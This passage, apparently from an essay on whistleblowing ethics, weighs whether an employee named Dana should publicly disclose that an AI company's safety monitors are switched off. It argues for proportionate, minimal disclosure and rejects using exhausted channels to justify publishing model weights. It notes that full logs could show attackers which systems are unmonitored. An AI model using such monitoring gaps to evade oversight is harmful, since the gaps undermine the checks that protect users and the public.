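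Dana still has to show that disclosure would be right. The danger must be serious enough, and the disclosure must have a reasonable prospect of getting the monitors switched on within ten days. If a reporter would need a month to check the story, she would be breaking her promise with almost no prospect of getting that result. She must also reveal no more than she needs to. An attacker might learn from the full logs which of the company's systems are unmonitored, but not from a single sentence about the seven tests, though even that sentence would breach her contract.

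People with bad causes can exhaust internal and legal channels too. An engineer who wanted to publish the weights of the most capable models could make the case to managers, directors, state officials and Congress and be turned down every time, but publishing them would still be wrong.
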